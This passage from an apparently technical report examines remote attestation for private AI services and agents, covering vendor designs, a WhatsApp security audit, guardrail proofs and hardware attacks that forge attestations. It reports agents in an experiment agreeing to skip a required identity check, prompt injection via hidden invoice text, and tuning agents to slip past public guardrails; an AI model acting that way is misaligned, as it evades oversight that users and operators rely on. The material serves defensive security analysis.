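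Their argument shows that users must trust the maker of the hardware, but not that the operator must also be the verifier. Apple makes its own chips too, but its phones send requests only to servers running publicly logged software, so Apple could not secretly change that software without also subverting the hardware or the log. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a partial equivalent, a public ledger with the hashes of its server programs. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

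Meta's Private Processing lets people use AI on their WhatsApp messages, for example to summarise unread ones. The WhatsApp app itself checks the server. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026), the app has a built-in copy of the root key from AMD, the processor's maker, and a list of minimum firmware versions. It sends the server a nonce, verifies the signed report, and requires proof that the server's software appears in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The report also contains a hash of the key that the server uses for the connection, which makes it harder for an impostor to relay a genuine server's evidence.

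Meta says that an attempt to weaken the protection must either stop data from reaching the server or become publicly discoverable. The second outcome protects users less, since people may have already sent their messages before the attempt is discovered. It also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Meta acknowledges that the log is a simple list maintained by a third party, without the linked hashes that would let anyone detect a deletion.

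The app also refuses software that has expired or that Meta has revoked. Meta issues a new revocation list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list lasts 24 hours, so an attacker cannot hide a revocation for long by serving an old list. But if Cloudflare stopped signing, every server would fail the check within about a day.

Tinfoil sells access to openly published models and publishes the code that runs on its protected servers. The customer's software compares a server's measurements with those in Sigstore, a public log managed by the Linux Foundation. If they do not match, the software reports an error and blocks all connections. Tinfoil avoids outside attestation services because a customer who relied on one would only be trusting another remote server.

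The customer's software checks only a router, which reads each request and passes it to a suitable model server. The router checks the model servers. Its program lists the code each model must run, so Tinfoil cannot change the list without changing the router's measurement. Apple appears to do something similar. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published terms, reproduces a contents list from Apple's security guide in which nodes validate one another on the device's behalf. Such chains mean the customer's device doesn't have to check every machine, but a fault in the router's checking code would affect every server behind it.

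### Attesting the graphics chip

The main processor's attestation covers the confidential virtual machine, but that machine has to send the user's text to a graphics processor (GPU) or similar accelerator to run the model. If the software does not check that device, a dishonest operator could attach a GPU with altered firmware or disabled protections. The main processor's evidence would still match the expected values because nothing inside the virtual machine had changed.

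GPUs built for confidential computing therefore produce their own evidence. NVIDIA's H100, which Meta uses, signs its reports with a key unique to that chip, and NVIDIA certifies the key much as a TPM's maker does. When the GPU starts, a root of trust on the chip verifies the NVIDIA-signed firmware before running it and records measurements. In confidential mode, the chip also locks debugging connections that could expose data.

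Two separate reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU, do not show that the two chips are working together. The virtual machine's software has to connect them. Meta describes how this happens during boot:

1. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report.
2. It validates the report and compares the measurements with reference values that Meta fetched from NVIDIA beforehand. For some firmware, it accepts only the versions that Meta has installed in its data centres.
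3. If everything matches, boot continues and the driver sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU.
4. If anything does not match, the virtual machine shuts down.

The program that makes this comparison is part of the virtual machine, so the processor measures it. A phone that verifies the processor's report can therefore confirm that the server runs software that would have shut down if the GPU had failed the comparison. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes the same arrangement and notes that customers who verify the processor also indirectly verify the GPU. They also rely on the comparison program being free of mistakes.

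The evidence can also go to an outside verifier, such as Intel's Trust Authority, which has software that collects the report from the GPU's driver and sends it to the service. A verifier that runs locally still needs reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so a fault at NVIDIA could prevent a sound server from completing its check.

A GPU that passes attestation can still leave data unencrypted. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, and H100s that share a model do not encrypt the links between them. To protect the links, Meta relies partly on their speed and on the fact that nobody yet sells equipment to tap them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation can encrypt the links, and NVIDIA says Apple's service on Google Cloud uses Blackwell chips.

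Google runs its models on accelerators it designs, called TPUs, and anchors their attestation in its Titan chip, so the same company makes the accelerator, operates the server and verifies the evidence. Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust reduces this dependence on a single company, which would matter even more to rival states checking each other's AI chips.

### Keys that only a verified server receives

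The services above protect users from the operator. A model's developer may want the same protection for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. If the developer rents servers or installs the model on a customer's premises, it can store the weights in encrypted form and keep the key elsewhere. The server then has to earn the key:

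1. The virtual machine starts without the key and generates a key pair of its own.
2. It sends the developer's key service its attestation evidence, which includes its new public key.
3. The key service checks the signatures, the nonce and the measurements, and may also require evidence from the GPU.
4. If everything passes, the key service encrypts the weights' key to the virtual machine's public key.
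5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

If the check fails or the key service breaks down, the operator has only an encrypted file. The design fails closed without needing an alarm, because the server cannot run the model until it receives the decryption key.

However, the key service cannot take back a key it has released. If the developer discovers a flaw in the approved software, it can refuse further key requests, but machines already running keep the weights in memory until they restart. Regular restarts limit how long that lasts.

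Google applies the same idea to users' requests. Its own paper describes giving a secret key to servers that pass attestation. In the more detailed account by Anderson and colleagues, the key stays in Keystore, which decrypts for the server. This makes access easier to withdraw, because tokens from Borg Prime expire and Keystore stops decrypting for a server without a valid one.

### What the hash leaves out

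An attestation verifies only what was measured. A server's behaviour also depends on files it reads later, such as a setting that turns off a safety filter, a hidden instruction to the model, or the model's weights. If the measurement does not cover these files, an operator can change them and the server will still pass the check. A complete measurement covers, directly or through a chain of hashes, everything that can change what the server does.

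Boot measurements usually leave out a model's weights, so Tinfoil links the weights to the measurement through a chain of hashes. It computes a single hash that represents all the weights and writes it into a configuration file. It then puts the hash of that file into the kernel's command line, a short list of settings that the kernel receives at start-up. The processor measures the command line, so changing one weight would change both hashes and therefore the processor's measurement. Hashing a whole model before use could take a long time, so a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity instead checks each block of the disk as the server reads it.

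Meta also records hashes of its models and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. It does not publish the models or prompts themselves. An outside researcher can therefore tell when a prompt has changed, but not whether the new instructions are objectionable.

Even when all of the software is measured, it can surprise users who do not know what it does. Private Processing, for example, can search the web by sending up to five short queries per prompt out of the protected environment in plain text. Users can see the queries and switch this off. But the attestation is the same whether or not a query contains something private, because sending queries is part of what the measured program does.

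### The audit of the WhatsApp design

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with access to source code and working servers, and returned twice in the spring to review Meta's fixes. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* that they saw no sign of user data being available to Meta during processing. They also confirmed that the WhatsApp app refuses to connect to a server that shows evidence of tampering.

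The serious problems lay in what counted as evidence. The consultants made 28 findings. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the firm's online list, rates eight of them as high severity:

| Finding | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| The measurement left out environment variables | An insider could make the server load malicious code |
| The measurement left out tables describing the hardware | A false device could read protected memory |
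| Attestations had no freshness check | An attacker could reuse a stolen one indefinitely |
| The app trusted the firmware's own report of its patch level | Old, vulnerable firmware could pass as current |
| The app accepted AMD chips that were not Meta's | A chip that an attacker had broken elsewhere could pass |
| Model servers did not verify the GPU's attestation | User data could reach an unprotected GPU |
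| The app did not enforce the log's separate categories | Researchers could not reliably list all the software that handled user data |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the server software from public source code | They could not easily confirm what the software did |

Six of the eight could have led to a forged pass or something close to it, which automatic refusal would not have stopped.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how some of these attacks would have worked. The server read its environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) from a file after the processor had taken the measurement. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program before anything else. A malicious Meta employee could have used it to add code that copied every message to another machine, and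 the measurement would still have been correct. Meta now restricts the characters these variables may contain and rejects dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD.

The hardware tables, which an operating system reads at start-up to learn which devices it has, allowed a similar attack. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device in them and had the virtual machine give that device access to protected memory. Meta fixed this with a new bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

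Meta filtered one input and added the other to the boot check. Trail of Bits recommends that developers always either measure an input or treat it as hostile. Filtering is riskier because a developer has to foresee every dangerous value, whereas any change to a measured input changes its hash.

Without a freshness check, an attacker who extracted a server's keys once could have saved them with the server's attestation and used both long afterward to run a fake server, anywhere in the world, that WhatsApp would accept. Meta now includes a random number from the app in every attestation to show that it is fresh.

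By the end of the second fix review, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 findings and partly resolved four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, open and explained why. It fully resolved six of the high-severity findings and partly resolved two. Trail of Bits recommended another review of the GPU check once Meta had finished building it, and Meta described the check as part of the boot process in its October 2026 paper. The audit did not include physical attacks or an examination of AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, so it provides little evidence about whether the roots of trust can be trusted.

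In one of the minor findings, the consultants warned that verification of private files, such as models and prompts, might fail silently. A silent failure would trigger neither automatic refusal nor a human fallback.

### Where people come in

None of the four companies describes having a person decide what to do with a request after a check fails. They deliberately keep their own staff out of that decision. An employee who could approve an unverified server would be the kind of insider these systems are designed to keep out, and a criminal who stole that employee's password could do the same. Apple leaves remote login and debugging tools off its nodes, even for use in an outage. Google also rules out "break glass" access, the emergency override that many systems keep for administrators.

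This objection does not apply to the user, who is already entitled to see the data. A phone could show a message that no verified server was found and let the user choose whether to send the request anyway. But most users would have no good way to decide. The bank's reviewer in the earlier example could call a software vendor to ask about a mismatch, while someone who wants a summary of their messages has nobody to ask and a strong incentive to tap "yes". An operator who wanted the data could also cause failures on purpose until people got used to the question.

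Refusal does little harm here as well, which favours making it automatic. If WhatsApp cannot summarise someone's unread messages, that person can read them. A hospital that depended on such a service for urgent decisions would have more to lose if it stopped, and so more reason to want a person on call.

Most of the human checking happens before a server handles any data. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, before sealing it. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again against independent records while an outside observer watches. The server receives the certificate that phones check for only after this second check. In Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), management vouches for the controls over the system that provisions these servers.

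When a server fails attestation, operators mainly keep it out of use. Google assigns its private AI programs only to machines that run the intended software, and a server whose attestation does not match gets no credentials. At Meta, a virtual machine that cannot verify its GPU shuts itself down. Tinfoil's router never sends requests to a model server that fails attestation. It repeats the check periodically, drops servers whose attestation has expired, and publishes a list of those it has excluded. The companies say much less about who examines an excluded server, or what that person must establish before the server is used again.

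Staff also decide, for all users at once, what to do when approved software or hardware turns out to be faulty. Meta can add a bad release to its revocation list, after which the app will refuse any server that runs it. If a flaw weakens the service's guarantees and no fix is close, Meta says it will "evaluate disabling" Private Processing and the features that depend on it. Hess and colleagues urged the company to prepare such responses in advance for every component.

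## Attested records and safeguards for AI agents

The private AI services described above use attestation to protect what people send to a model. An AI agent also acts on people's behalf, for example by paying bills or answering customers, so people may want evidence of what it did and which safeguards it ran. Two prototypes from 2026 try to supply this evidence. Sokolov's prototype ties an agent's record of an action to the state of the machine that made the record. The prototype in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lets a user check that a particular safety filter ran before an agent replied.

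### Tying an action record to a machine

Sokolov calls the agent's signed record an action evidence package. It lists what the agent did, who or what authorised the action, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. Because the agent's own software writes the record, the design adds a TPM quote as evidence from outside that software.

The link between the two is the quote's extra-data field, which often holds just a nonce. Suppose the bank's agent has paid a supplier. The check would then run like this:

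1. The verifier sends the agent's server a fresh nonce.
2. The server hashes the recorded outcome, joins the hash to the nonce and gives the result to the TPM as extra data.
3. The TPM signs the extra data together with its registers, one of which holds a measurement of the model.
4. The verifier hashes the outcome in the record it received, joins that hash to its own nonce and compares the result with the signed extra data.
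5. It compares the registers with their reference values.

With the toy hash from the measured boot example, an outcome coded as 418250 hashes to 820. If the nonce is 356, the TPM signs 820356. If someone later changes the outcome in the record to 418950, the hash becomes 232, and the verifier rejects the record because the signed number is 820356 instead of 232356. Nobody can sign 232356 without the TPM's key.

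The quote describes the machine at the moment of signing, so the server has to request it close to the time of the action. A quote signed a week later would show only that the server was in good order at that point.

The binding method is not new, since Intel's SGX reports already have a field for this purpose. Sokolov claims as new only the combination of an agent's record with hardware evidence and a shared set of verdicts.

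### Two verdicts on one action

The check produces one verdict about authority and another about the machine. The record and the operator's policy determine whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate (the record is too incomplete to tell). The quote determines whether the platform is, in Sokolov's terms, attested (a match), contested (a mismatch) or expired (stale evidence).

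Keeping the verdicts separate helps an investigator. If the bank's approved agent pays a supplier without valid approval, the result is unauthorised and attested, and the bank should look at its permissions or the agent's behaviour. If the record shows valid approval but the model's measurement is wrong, the result is authorised and contested. Sokolov considers this the most interesting failure, because anyone reading only the log would see a properly approved payment.

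"Authorised" is a little misleading here, because it means only that the record contains a valid approval. The bank still has to decide whether that approval covered what was running.

The experiment mentioned earlier, with an emulated TPM, produced all three platform verdicts and added a fourth case to test the binding itself:

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good state and fresh nonce | Attested | The signature, nonce and registers all match |
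| Different value in the model's register | Contested | The signature is valid, but the registers differ from the reference |
| Old quote sent in answer to a new nonce | Expired | The nonce is wrong |
| Forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected | The outcome does not match the signed extra data |

The binding worked as designed, but the TPM, the model's hash and the action record were all artificial, and the verifier was a small stand-in that did not check a manufacturer's certificates. The record was also constructed to be authorised, so the experiment covered only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts.

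### A missing freshness check

In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) replaced the stand-in with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier that other developers maintain. The TPM was still emulated. This time the hash of the outcome went into a register, and the extra data held only the nonce. Veraison approved the good evidence and rejected both a swapped outcome and a quote with one altered byte.

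It had no equivalent of the "expired" verdict. Veraison issued a nonce for each session and repeated it in the signed result, which made the result look fresh. But the code for this type of quote never compared that nonce with the one inside the quote, so an attacker could replay an old quote from a healthy machine and pass. Sokolov read the code for Veraison's other types of evidence and found the same omission in its second TPM scheme, while three schemes for other hardware did compare the nonces.

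The repair consists of one line of code that extracts the nonce from the quote and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, the same quote passed in its own session and failed when Sokolov replayed it in a new one. Sokolov reported the problem in June 2026. In July a Veraison contributor proposed, and a maintainer approved, a change that extracts the nonce but does not include the policy. A relying party that uses such a verifier therefore has to confirm that the comparison is switched on.

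Veraison compares registers with values that it receives in advance, so for the test Sokolov had to supply a value that already included the correct outcome. Nobody could do that for a payment that has yet to happen. Sokolov's later proposal to the IETF, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026), suggests a solution that the experiment did not try. The verifier would receive the approved register value from before the action, add the record's hash itself, and check whether the result matches the signed value, much as it replays an event log.

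### What an attested record leaves open

Even on a real TPM, the design would show only that a quote from a particular machine included the hash of a particular record. If the recording software writes that the agent paid $500 when it paid $5,000, the TPM will sign the hash of the false record. Sokolov acknowledges that the binding "does not turn a self-reported action or outcome into an independently observed fact."

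The bank can better establish what happened by comparing the record with evidence from other sources. In Sokolov's payment example, a person approves a mandate that lets an agent pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before an expiry date. Whoever relies on the record checks that the mandate is valid and covers the payment, that the record matches what they observed themselves, and that the action identifier hasn't been used before. If an attacker attached the wrong mandate to a payment, the payment would fail these checks even though the machine's attestation was valid.

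Missing records are harder to detect. Kamimura (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording*, points out that a system can pass attestation and still leave events out of its log. Chaining the records reveals a deletion from the middle, but chaining alone does not reveal that someone has cut off the end, and it cannot reveal an event the software never recorded.

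It may also be unclear which program requested a signature. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for giving agents hardware-protected login keys, notes that hardware stops people copying a key, but most desktop operating systems cannot attest which program asked to use it. Malicious software on the same computer might therefore obtain a genuine signature on a record the agent never made. Running each agent in its own small virtual machine, with its own attestation, might help, but *Agent Authenticator* does not yet implement this.

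An auditor usually cannot settle such doubts by running the model again, because language models generally generate text partly at random and the same question can produce a different answer. Sokolov observes that repeating a run exactly would require the model, its settings and the state of the random-number generator, and that even then small rounding differences between chips could change the result.

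### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is software that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and blocks the ones it judges unsafe. Someone who talks to an agent on a messaging platform has to trust the developer's claim that a guardrail is running. The developer could prove it by publishing the whole agent, but may regard the agent's instructions as a trade secret.

Jin and colleagues get around this by making the guardrail public and keeping the agent private. Their system works as follows:

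1. The developer puts the open-source guardrail into a wrapper program, through which all the agent's inputs and outputs must pass.
2. A trusted execution environment loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent, which is not part of the measurement.
4. The agent answers a question, and the wrapper applies the guardrail.
5. The environment signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the question and the answer.
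6. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the question and answer, and compares both results with the signed ones.

The signature shows that the answer came from the wrapper, and the public code shows that everything the wrapper outputs goes through the guardrail first. The user learns nothing about the agent's private instructions.

The prototype used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate tools and chat on its owner's behalf, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. It ran in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment, so users must trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. Jin and colleagues tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki searches the web to check factual claims.

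In tests, verification caught all ten attempts to run altered guardrail code, as well as 100 attempts to alter the attestation and 100 to alter the agent's reply. The tests show that the checks are implemented correctly, but they did not include attacks on the enclave or on the wrapper from inside.

The protection made each task between 25% and 38% slower:

| Task | Ordinary server | Protected server | Increase |
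|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply to a message from the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Reply to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and verifying one took about five thousandths of a second. These delays are tolerable for a chatbot, and the fact check itself is a much bigger burden than the protection around it.

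Hosting cost 18.5 times as much ($0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104) because the enclave must hold the whole system in memory, which requires a larger machine. That is about $140 instead of $8 for a month of continuous use. A business could easily afford this, but a hobbyist running a free bot might not want to pay it.

### What the guardrail proof does not show

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety. The simplest reason is that guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe text. Loki caught 81% of false answers but also flagged 39% of true ones. An unsafe reply that the guardrail misses still comes with a valid proof.

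Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test an agent against it in private until misleading replies get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with bad advice. Such an agent might do more harm than one with no proof, because its users would be less wary.

Keeping the guardrail secret would make it harder to study, but users would then have a hash of a program that no outsider could inspect. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines AI with cryptography, describes a compromise in which a language model inside a trusted execution environment reads the private code and scores it, and the hardware ties the score to the code's hash. Users would then depend on the inspecting model, which can miss a flaw or be misled by a trick hidden in the code.

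The private agent is also a risk to the wrapper because it runs inside the same enclave. If it can execute commands there, it might switch off the guardrail after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only text instructions. This prevents the problem for simple agents, but it also rules out private code.

Finally, neither of the AI models in the safety test, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard, ran in the enclave. The wrapper sent text to them through other companies' online services. The attestation covers the code that makes these calls, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but it can't check which model answered. If a provider replaced Llama Guard with a weaker filter, every proof would still verify. A developer could prevent this by running Llama Guard, whose weights are public, on attested hardware, but that would cost more.

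The chat version of the prototype leaves the user's question out of the signed hash. Its proof therefore shows that the guardrail handled the reply, but not which question the reply answered.

### Why a verified model can still misbehave

Even if engineers fixed all of these problems, so that the bank knew exactly which model, guardrail and tools its agent was using, the agent could still do the wrong thing in several ways.

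The agent could mistakenly pay an invoice twice because two suppliers have similar names. Someone could also manipulate it with a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads. For example, an invoice might contain a line in tiny print telling the agent to send the money to a new account. The invoice arrives after the model is measured, so the model's hash stays the same. The model could also be misaligned, with aims from its training that differ from its owner's. In that case, a matching hash confirms that the bank is running the misaligned model.

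Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, distinguish the integrity of the platform from the behaviour of the agent running on it. They argue that attestation can verify both for a program whose code and course of execution are fixed in advance, because anyone who knows the code knows what it will do. An agent, however, works out its course as it runs. Removing the randomness from a language model would do little to make it predictable. It would always give the same answer to the same input, but its developers still could not tell from the weights how it would respond to an input they had not tried.

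Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which agents had to prove their identities to each other before working together. In one run, the two agents agreed that only one of them would do so, although their instructions required both to. The experimenters concluded that the models had treated the rule as open to negotiation. Attesting the models would not have prevented this, since nobody had tampered with them. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that ordinary, fixed code outside the model has to enforce such checks. The same applies to a human fallback, because an agent that decides whether its own attestation has failed can also decide to carry on.

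### Could hardware attest to an agent's capabilities?

Some engineers want attestation to cover more than the platform. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), a proposal to the IETF, defines capability attestation as "the process of proving what an agent can do". The agent would present a signed token that lists its tools, planning methods, models and operating limits, along with a fingerprint of its main model and endorsements from outside bodies. The proposal lapsed in December 2025 without adoption.

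Agents already describe themselves in a similar way under A2A, a protocol Google published in 2025 for communication between agents. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" listing its abilities. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, points out that the operator writes the card and no third party confirms it, so a malicious operator can put anything in it. A signature would show who wrote the card, which is useful for assigning blame later, but not whether the card is accurate.

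Hardware can support some of these claims much better than others:

| Claim | What attestation can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a certain model | The hash of the weights, if they load inside the measured environment | How the model will behave |
| It has only certain tools | The list of tools at start-up, if measured code blocks all others | What the agent will do with them |
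| It cannot spend more than $1,000 | That measured code enforces the limit | Errors in the code, and ways around it |
| It passed a safety test | That a certain test ran on a certain model and gave a certain score | Whether the test predicts behaviour in use |
| It reasons well | That somebody signed the claim | Whether the claim is true |

The first row already fails for many agents, because they reach their models through a company's online service. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a similar token with a hash for each model. For a proprietary model behind such a service, the token would carry only a name, which the verifier matches with an endorsement from the provider. That endorsement is a promise by the provider, and the agent's hardware provides no evidence for it.

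The second row is more promising. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the set of tools an agent has when it starts and including that set in the measurement. Another company could then verify that the agent has exactly those tools for the rest of the session. They present the idea as speculative, and it would not suit agents that load new tools as they work.

They also point out that individually harmless tools can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer files and send email can leak the files. Broad tools weaken the guarantee further. Huang's sample token lists web access and the ability to run code, and an agent with both can do most of what a person can do at a computer. A verifier would learn far more from a short list of narrow tools, such as "look up an invoice" and "pay an approved supplier".

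Test results come closest to evidence of behaviour. Jin and colleagues mention earlier work by Schnabl and colleagues in which safety tests run inside a trusted execution environment, so users can verify that they are talking to a model that passed. This prevents a developer from inventing a score or quietly substituting another model. But the score is based on past answers to chosen questions, and an attacker will look for questions the test left out.

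So hardware can provide capability attestation in a limited sense. It can put an upper bound on what an agent can reach, if fixed code enforces that bound, and it can tie test results to a model. It cannot show that the agent will use its permissions as its owner intends.

### Checking the facts behind an action

Another approach is to focus less on the agent and check the circumstances of each important action. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) compares this to prescribing a controlled drug, which requires a valid licence and a verified patient record, whatever the doctor's private reasoning.

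In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent cannot carry out a high-risk action itself. It declares the action to a central service, which gives it an identifier for the request and a list of the evidence required. To release new software, for example, the agent must collect signed statements from a testing system, a code-review system and a security scanner. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse it for another release. The central service refuses the release if a statement is missing, and otherwise allows it only if the tests passed, at least two reviewers approved and the scanner found no serious flaws.

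Making an agent present signed records before it takes risky actions would stop some failures that attestation of the agent would miss. For example, a manipulated agent could not release untested software, because it cannot forge the testing system's signature. Each action covered would take longer and need extra engineering, and an organisation would have to decide beforehand which actions are risky enough to require signed records. It would also have to trust the systems that sign them, since a signature shows only that the testing system reported success.

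Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the design cannot verify that an agent's request matches what its owner wanted. An agent could release well-tested software that its owner never asked for, or divide a harmful plan into steps that each meet the rules. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests also having a person review new or unusual patterns of requests. This review could apply even when every signature is valid.

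## Attestations that pass when they should fail

A human fallback starts only when an attestation check fails, so a forged attestation that passes doesn't trigger it. The bank's agent keeps its permissions, the key service releases the key to the model's weights, and the phone sends its user's data, all without anyone calling the reviewer. Automatic refusal fails in the same way because it also depends on a failed check.

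A better reviewer cannot make up for forged passes, because the reviewer sees only the systems that fail a check. In the earlier illustration, the reviewer stopped 80% of the compromised systems that failed. If a fifth of compromised systems can forge a pass, the share stopped falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only 80%. The actual protection could be weaker still, because attackers who can forge a pass are probably also the ones who do the most damage afterwards.

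Since October 2025, researchers have demonstrated several ways to forge a passing attestation, or to make a genuine one worthless, on the kinds of processor that private AI services use.

### DDRop: old memory that looks new

Confidential virtual machines keep their memory encrypted, but the processor cannot check whether the data it reads back is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops the owner from adding a new line, the old line remains and still makes sense.

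Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do not guarantee memory freshness, meaning that data read from memory is the latest version written there. A nonce does not provide this guarantee, because it shows only that the signature is recent, not that the signed values are current. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), these designs omit the guarantee so that encryption can cover the large memories of cloud servers. To detect stale data, a processor needs a trustworthy way to track the current version of every block of memory, and a server with a terabyte of memory has about 16 billion 64-byte blocks.

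DDRop is an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. It drops chosen writes without causing an error, so the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting research and assembly. Someone can install it in minutes on a single visit, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The attacker must also control the server's hypervisor and its BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, but confidential computing is supposed to protect customers even then.

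The worst result for attestation is on Intel TDX. The attacker starts their own virtual machine, with any backdoor they like. By silently dropping certain writes, they gain access to memory that only Intel's trusted firmware should be able to change. There they write an approved machine's launch measurement (the record of what a machine started with) over their own, and TDX then signs the false value.

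In the toy example from the start of the report, the altered server's register held 895. The attacker wanted it to read 570, but software could only extend the register. DDRop in effect lets the attacker write 570 directly. The chip is genuine, the signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the value matches, so a hospital that checked this server would send it patient records.

The team also found a way to read another customer's virtual machine without forging anything. They switched it into debug mode, which lets the host copy its memory in readable form, and then restored the original settings. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working. The victim's attestation is unchanged afterwards and still describes the software accurately, but the customer can no longer infer from it that the machine's memory is secret. TDX's stricter, optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents this attack, but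 it does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own machine.

DDRop also works against Intel's Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. The device can interfere with protected machines on AMD, but the team forged attestation only on TDX. The Hacker News reports that DDRop is the first device to alter what DDR5 memory holds, and the first to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they were easier to notice because they had to slow the memory down, while DDRop runs at full speed.

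### Mior: forging AMD reports in software

*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that forges attestation reports on AMD SEV-SNP using software alone, so the attacker does not need to open the server.

When an AMD server starts, a security processor on the chip fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. SEV-SNP relies on this table to keep the hypervisor out. Researchers redirected the security processor's writes to memory on a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor checks its writes by reading the values back, which would not reveal the redirection because the card could return the right values. Start-up therefore finished without an error, although part of the real table was still blank.

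The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, the team read and changed a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In the second, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software.

The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which most AI servers have. The team ran it on one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be vulnerable too, but could not test them.

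Mior is at least the third attack on the same table in little over a year. *RMPocalypse* (2025) broke SEV-SNP on every AMD processor that supports it. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde misdirected the security processor's memory traffic in another way and also forged attestation reports. The three flaws are separate, and AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior.

*SKYFALL*, which became public in the same week as Mior, shows that a hypervisor can, without forging anything, recover data that a protected machine leaves in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key this way. They had altered the test machine to pause while the key was exposed, which a real victim would not do, but they say an attacker could reach the same point by stepping through the machine's execution.

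When a model developer releases keys only to verified servers, a server can pass the check with a genuine report and receive a key that the host may then be able to read. The developer would have no failed check or forged report to reveal the problem.

### TEE.fail: stealing the signing key

In DDRop and Mior, a genuine chip signs a false measurement. TEE.fail extracts secret keys, including the ones that sign attestations. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published it in October 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), its interposer costs less than $1,000 to build from off-the-shelf electronics and works against both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel. The attack takes three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

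The device only monitors traffic between the processor and memory. *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the device reads the encrypted form of data that has few possible values and builds a dictionary from it. This is possible if the encryption does not hide repetition, so that the same value in the same place always encrypts to the same result. An eavesdropper who has learned what one encrypted value means can then recognise it every time it reappears.

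A stolen attestation key is more useful to a forger than a single false report, because the forger can use it to sign any measurement with any nonce. They can do this on a machine with no protection, even if the original server is switched off or on another continent.

SecurityWeek reports that the theft also undermines attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, although the attack is on the main processor. Customers of services such as Tinfoil verify the GPU only through the processor's report. If someone forges that report, the software that should have checked the GPU may never have run. The customer would still conclude that the GPU was protected, while the operator could be running the model with the GPU's protections off and reading every prompt.

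### A genuine server, but the wrong connection

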